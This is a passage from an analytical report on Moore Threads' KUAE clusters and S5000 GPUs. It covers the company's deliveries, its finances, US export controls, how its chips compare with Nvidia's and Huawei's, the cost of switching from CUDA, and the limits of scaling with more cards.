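JD Cloud announced its plan for the cluster at a company conference in September 2026, according to TechNode's *JD Cloud plans 100,000-GPU computing cluster powered by Moore Threads* (2026). It would use the cluster to develop JD's JoyAI models and offer computing capacity to other companies. The project therefore has an obvious user from the start, while it wasn't clear whether the three 2024 projects did.

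The order for 100,000 cards is still only a plan. Neither TechNode nor Global Times gives a site, a price, a schedule or the model of card. Even at 46,000 yuan per card, the order would be worth 4.6 billion yuan, three times Moore Threads' 2025 revenue, so deliveries on that scale would be easy to see in the company's accounts.

The announcement also suited government policy. In a plan published two days earlier, China's industry ministry had called for clusters of 10,000, 100,000 or more cards and for more use of Chinese chips.

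### The 20,000 cards of December 2026

The 20,000 S5000s that Moore Threads announced on 6 December 2026 are its largest delivery to a single cluster so far. The end customer told the company that all the cards were powered on, according to 每日经济新闻's *摩尔线程：2万卡全功能GPU产品已全部交付并完成集群点亮* (2026). Training has not started yet, but 财经网's *又一国产GPU万卡落地！摩尔线程交付2万张S5000* (2026) leaves this out, so a reader could easily conclude that it has.

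None of these reports names the customer. It seems unlikely to be JD Cloud, even though JD Cloud had announced a much larger project in September. Moore Threads named JD Cloud then, and would have had little reason to withhold the name in December if this order were the first fifth of the same project.

It is also doubtful that Moore Threads sold this customer a KUAE system. The reports describe a delivery of GPU products and don't mention KUAE. Moore Threads learned from the customer that the cluster had started up, but the supplier of a complete cluster would normally install it and know this first-hand.

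The most direct evidence is in DoNews' *摩尔线程MTT S5000 GPU完成2万卡批量交付* (2026), which reports that the end customer led the cluster's construction and bought the cards through server makers and distributors. The article is automatically generated, so this detail could be wrong, but it fits the other two clues. The customer most likely bought servers with S5000s inside and arranged the network and storage without Moore Threads. If so, the largest known S5000 cluster isn't strictly a KUAE cluster, and Moore Threads' published efficiency figures for KUAE may not apply to it.

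### What the accounts show

Revenue is better evidence of deliveries than an announcement, because a company normally has to hand over goods before recording a sale. The auditor of the accounts for 2022 to mid-2025 also checked important contracts and asked major customers to confirm them.

The figures below come from the annual report, Moore Threads' first-quarter report (2026), Global Times and 财经网. The figures for the second and third quarters of 2026 are differences between published totals.

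| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit or loss (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | 438 | −1,618 |
| 2025, first quarter | 289 | −112 |
| 2025, second quarter | 413 | −158 |
| 2025, third quarter | 83 | −453 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 721 | −277 |
| 2026, first quarter | 738 | 29 |
| 2026, second quarter | 998 | About −41 |
| 2026, third quarter | 1,553 | Profit, amount not given |

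Moore Threads is delivering far more hardware than in 2024, but without one-off items it would have lost 54 million yuan in the first quarter of 2026.

Press reports say clusters made up over 42% of Moore Threads' revenue in 2024, or about 184 million yuan. The annual report doesn't confirm this, as it gives only a total for all cloud products.

Clusters may have become a larger share of Moore Threads' sales. The company attributed its growth partly to KUAE sales, according to Global Times. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods) also fell from 69% in the first half of 2025 to 57% in the first half of 2026. Selling more clusters could explain the drop, because Moore Threads probably earns less on the servers and network equipment it buys for them than on its own cards. But lower card prices or more expensive components would also have reduced the margin.

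#### The fall in the third quarter of 2025

The annual report doesn't explain why revenue dropped to 83 million yuan in the third quarter of 2025. The most likely reason is a gap between large orders. At the end of 2024, customers had paid 173 million yuan for goods they hadn't yet received. By the end of June 2025, this had fallen to 5 million yuan, according to the audited accounts. The annual report attributes the year's decline in prepayments to the delivery of key projects, so Moore Threads had probably finished those projects by June and had few prepaid orders left.

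Moore Threads has so few customers that a short delay can sharply reduce a quarter's revenue. Its second-largest customer spent 397 million yuan in all of 2025, nearly as much as the company's total revenue in the second quarter. If a customer of that size receives its goods in October instead of September, most of a quarter's revenue shifts to the fourth quarter.

A shortage of S5000s could also have contributed. Moore Threads held 512 million yuan of inventory at the end of June, which would have sold for about 1.7 billion yuan at its margin for the previous six months. That was plenty in total, but it may have been components or older cards.

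The financial risk of new orders falls largely on Moore Threads. At the end of 2025, it had paid its suppliers 1.78 billion yuan in advance, while its customers had prepaid only 22 million yuan, so the company could be left with the parts if a large buyer withdrew.

#### Large customers and distributors

Moore Threads' five largest customers provided more than 80% of its revenue in every period from 2022 to mid-2025, according to CITIC Securities' sponsorship letter. For full-year 2025, the top five provided 91%. Three of them were new to the list that year, and none was a related party. Moore Threads withholds all five names in its annual report. US sanctions may be one reason. In October 2023, the US put the company on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, and some buyers may not want attention.

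Even the names of Moore Threads' customers might not reveal who uses its cards, because distributors accounted for 27% of revenue in 2025 and, judging by the growth rates in the annual report, about 58% in 2024. Moore Threads can normally record a sale to a distributor before an end user has installed the cards. A list of customers also can't be turned into a list of clusters, because one distributor may supply several clusters or supply the same cluster as other distributors.

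Direct sales can also hide the end user, because a server maker that buys cards and resells them inside its machines may count as a direct customer. The 20,000-card order could therefore appear in the 2026 accounts as purchases by several server makers and distributors, without the cluster's operator being listed as a customer.

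## How well KUAE substitutes for Nvidia in China

Global Times wrote in August 2026 that people often call Moore Threads "China's Nvidia" or an "Nvidia alternative". Whether the label fits depends on whether Chinese buyers can get KUAE, whether it can do the same work as Nvidia's products, what switching costs, and whether it is really made in China. KUAE does best on availability, mainly because Chinese companies can now buy so little from Nvidia.

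### What Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia

The best Nvidia chip the US allows in China is the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it began reviewing H200 export applications case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned.

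Few of the approved chips have arrived. US records list more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips that officials approved for China between December 2025 and May 2026 as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*. China also limits imports. It let in the first H200s only in August, under case-by-case licences, and buyers had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. Another 600,000 or so were in Hong Kong because Beijing wouldn't approve large-scale imports.

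On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast, according to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026).

A day earlier, the US had issued rules that keep advanced American chips out of foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Renting Nvidia chips abroad had been one of the main ways around the export ban.

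A Chinese lab that wants thousands of new cards therefore has to look mainly to Chinese suppliers. But Moore Threads owes much of this opportunity to the two governments, and they could take it away. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, about ten times Moore Threads' third-quarter revenue. The H200s in Hong Kong could do the training work of at least 800,000 S5000s, based on the training speeds estimated earlier. If Beijing let them in, demand for KUAE clusters could fall sharply. Beijing seems unlikely to do so for now, since it would rather build demand for its own chip industry, according to Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher cited by Technopolis News.

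### Whether the S5000 is made in China

The US added Moore Threads to its Entity List in October 2023. Suppliers therefore need a US licence to send it American goods, software or technology, and US officials normally refuse to grant one. The restriction also covers many chips that foreign factories make with American equipment or software, which makes it very hard for Moore Threads to use TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's H200.

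In its annual report, Moore Threads says the listing limits its purchases of American materials and its use of design tools and licensed chip designs that contain American technology. The company has changed its supply chain in response, but warns that new suppliers may cost more and that in an extreme case further sanctions could cut its revenue sharply.

Moore Threads doesn't name the factory that makes the S5000's chip. The most likely candidate is SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, but this is an inference from the sanctions.

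The source of the S5000's memory is also unclear. At the S4000's speed of 16 gigabits per second per line, the S5000 would need 800 data lines to reach 1.6 TB/s, while the S4000 has 384. It therefore almost certainly uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit right beside the processor. Three foreign companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, have dominated HBM production, and the US restricted exports of it to China in December 2024. Moore Threads could be using older stock, Chinese memory or both.

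Moore Threads' accounts show that its purchasing changed considerably after the Entity List decision. Related parties, which are companies tied to it by, for example, a large shareholding or a shared director, supplied 7% of its purchases in 2023 and 36% in 2024, according to CITIC Securities' sponsorship letter. In 2025, three of its five largest suppliers were new to the top five. Related parties among the five sold it 478 million yuan of goods. The third, fourth and fifth largest suppliers together sold it only 375 million yuan, so at least one of the two largest must have been a related party.

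Moore Threads also doubled its inventory in 2025, to 1.33 billion yuan, partly to protect itself against supply problems. The extra stock gives the company more time to respond if a supplier drops out, but it could lose money on that stock if a newer card makes it obsolete.

The S5000 is a Chinese design, but nobody outside the supply chain can say how much of it comes from Chinese factories. The first KUAE servers had Intel processors and could use Nvidia network adapters, and a shortage of either could delay a delivery even if the GPUs were ready.

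### How the S5000 compares with Nvidia's and Huawei's chips

The table lists the makers' peak speeds, excluding the speedup some chips get by skipping zeros. The S5000's 16-bit speed is estimated as half its advertised 1,000 TFLOPS, assuming that figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic. The 16-bit figure for Huawei's Ascend 950PR is also half its announced 8-bit speed.

| Card | 16-bit TFLOPS | 8-bit (FP8) TFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Direct link | Power |
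|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT S5000 | About 500 | 1,000 | 80 GB | 1.6 TB/s | About 800 GB/s | – |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 312 | No FP8 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | 400 W |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 989 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia H200 (2024) | 989 | 1,979 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | 700 W |
| Nvidia B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 4,500 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | 1,000 W |
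| Huawei Ascend 910C (2025) | About 800 | No FP8 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (2026) | About 500 | 1,000 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | – |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the S5000 is faster than Nvidia's A100 but slower than its H100. It has less than a quarter of the speed of the B200, which Nvidia has since followed with a newer generation, Vera Rubin. Huawei's 910C is also faster than the S5000 in 16-bit arithmetic and has twice the memory bandwidth. Huawei's 950PR matches the S5000 in arithmetic and memory bandwidth but has more memory and much faster links.

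Memory bandwidth is the S5000's weakest point, and even the A100 has more. This matters most when a trained model generates text, because the card has to read the model's parameters from memory for every new token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB in 8-bit form. An S5000 can read that about 23 times a second, which limits it to at most 23 tokens a second for a single user, compared with 69 on an H200. Low bandwidth slows training less, because training uses each parameter for many tokens at a time.

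Moore Threads has claimed that S5000 clusters are more efficient than foreign clusters of the same generation. It hasn't said which foreign GPU or which model it used, and there is no sign that anyone else took the measurements. The claim could be true if efficiency means model FLOPs utilization, since the company's 60% is higher than Meta's roughly 40% with H100s, but each S5000 would still train at only three quarters of an H100's speed. An S5000 cluster would easily outperform an A100 cluster of the same size, because an S5000's estimated 300 TFLOPS of useful work is close to an A100's theoretical peak.

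In its annual report, Moore Threads more modestly says that several of its cluster measures have reached "international mainstream" levels. The claim is fair for effective training time. Meta also reported just over 90%, on a larger cluster.

### What it costs to leave CUDA

The difficulty of switching depends mostly on how much low-level code a customer has written for Nvidia's GPUs. A team that builds models from PyTorch's standard operations may have little to change, because Moore Threads' plug-in uses nearly the same commands as the CUDA version. The company has adapted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu to its cards, some on the day of their release. Much of this work is for running finished models, which is easier than training them.

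Customers with their own CUDA code can use a conversion tool called MUSIFY. It helps because MUSA organizes work on the GPU in much the same way as CUDA, so the structure of a program can usually stay as it is. A conversion goes roughly like this:

1. MUSIFY searches the source code for CUDA names and replaces them with MUSA ones. For example, `cudaMalloc`, the command that reserves memory on the GPU, becomes `musaMalloc`.
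2. Calls to Nvidia's mathematical libraries become calls to Moore Threads' own, such as muBLAS for linear algebra and muDNN for neural networks.
3. The MUSA compiler translates the new source code into instructions for Moore Threads' chips.
4. Programmers fix whatever fails to compile, check the results and tune the program for speed.

The last step can take most of the time. MUSIFY can't convert a program that the customer has only in compiled form. Some of the fastest CUDA code contains instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level language, or relies on special features of Nvidia's chips, and programmers have to rewrite these parts. Even a program that converts cleanly may run slowly, because its author sized each piece of work for the memory and arithmetic units of a particular Nvidia GPU.

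Moore Threads trained a model, MusaCoder, to write GPU kernels, which is good evidence that a lot of manual work remains. The company would have had much less reason to do so if MUSIFY could produce fast code for every new operation. Cheng and colleagues describe the manual work of moving new operations between platforms and optimizing them as a major challenge for makers of newer chips, and note that new model designs often appear faster than chip makers can update their libraries. Switching from Nvidia therefore takes continuing work, though MusaCoder could reduce it if it works as well on customers' code as on its benchmark.

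MusaCoder also depended on CUDA. Its training material included CUDA tutorials and measurements from Nvidia's Nsight tools, which analyse programs running on Nvidia GPUs. Far less such material existed for other platforms.

This is partly because CUDA has existed since 2006 and has millions of developers, according to CITIC Securities, which concedes that CUDA's software ecosystem is hard to overtake. Moore Threads said in August 2026 that MUSA supported more than 800,000 developers. That figure probably overstates the number who write MUSA code for a living, since the 450,000 "developers and learners" the company reported for 2025 were users of its training platform.

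### Making up for weaker chips with more of them

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued in 2025 that China could make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because AI work is easy to divide among chips and China has plenty of energy. Zhang Jianzhong, the founder of Moore Threads, has called 10,000 cards the minimum for serious work on large models. Both had an interest in making these claims, since Zhang sells clusters and Huang wanted the US to relax export controls, which are harder to justify if China can get around them.

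There is still a good case that KUAE can substitute for Nvidia. At 300 TFLOPS of useful work per card, the 20,000 S5000s that a customer switched on in December 2026 would deliver 6 exaflops. Meta's 16,000 H100s delivered 6.4 exaflops while training the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. If Moore Threads' efficiency figures hold at this size, a Chinese company now has a cluster that could train a model of that class in about the same time.

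Good engineering can also narrow the S5000's gap with the H100. Moore Threads describes the efficiency of an "AI factory" as the product of five factors: the range of computing tasks it supports, the effective speed of each chip, the efficiency of each server, cluster efficiency and cluster stability. On the company's figures, high utilization already makes up part of the gap.

Huawei has already applied the same idea. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the peak speed of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 system. But the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CloudMatrix used 2.3 times as much power per operation.

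KUAE probably has a similar problem. An S5000 would have to draw no more than 525 watts to do as much training per watt as an H100, and no more than about 330 watts to match a B200 that trains at 40% of its peak. The much slower S4000 already draws up to 450 watts. Because China has abundant electricity, high power use is more likely to raise a cluster's running costs than to prevent anyone from building it.

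Buying more cards can make up for their lower speed, but it also makes failures more frequent. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days with about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. Matching 16,000 B200s would take about 49,000 S5000s. If these failed as often per card as Meta's did, the run would be interrupted about once an hour. With the 28 minutes lost per failure in the earlier example, the cluster would waste almost half its time. Moore Threads has developed a system that diagnoses faults during a run and restarts quickly, but the company has published no results for a cluster of this size.

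Adding cards also leaves each one idle for more of the time. In the first section's example, each copy of the model used 64 cards, in eight pipeline stages, and processed 32 sequences per step. With a simple schedule, the cards would be idle 18% of the time while the pipeline fills and drains. If the customer tripled the number of cards without increasing the total number of sequences per step, each copy would get only about 11 sequences and the idle share would rise to 40%. Training would then be only 2.2 times as fast, before counting network delays. Better schedules reduce the idle time. More sequences per step can also reduce it, but beyond a certain point the model learns little from the additional text.

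The most serious objection is that China doesn't have enough chips. Replacing one good chip with three weaker ones triples the number that factories have to make, and Moore Threads must compete for limited manufacturing capacity and memory. Its total revenue in the first nine months of 2026 would have paid for about 71,000 cards at 46,000 yuan each, the price estimated from the 2025 accounts, or 33,000 at 100,000 yuan. At either price, JD Cloud's planned 100,000 cards would take more than nine months of sales at that rate. The real price is unknown, and *Moore Threads Delivers 20,000 GPUs for a Single AI Cluster* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company didn't disclose the value of the 20,000-card order.

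Moore Threads' cloud products brought in 417 million yuan in 2024, about 0.6% of China's data-centre GPU market, which the market research firm Frost & Sullivan estimated at 68.7 billion yuan that year.

Even Huawei is far behind the largest American clusters. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Elon Musk said in 2025 that the first phase of Colossus 2 would have 550,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips. A cluster of that size has a 16-bit peak of at least 1,200 exaflops, which would put Horinger at about 87. The 20,000 S5000s have a peak of about 10 exaflops, roughly a ninth of Horinger's capacity and less than 1% of Colossus 2's. JD Cloud's 100,000 cards would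 have about 50 exaflops if they were S5000s.
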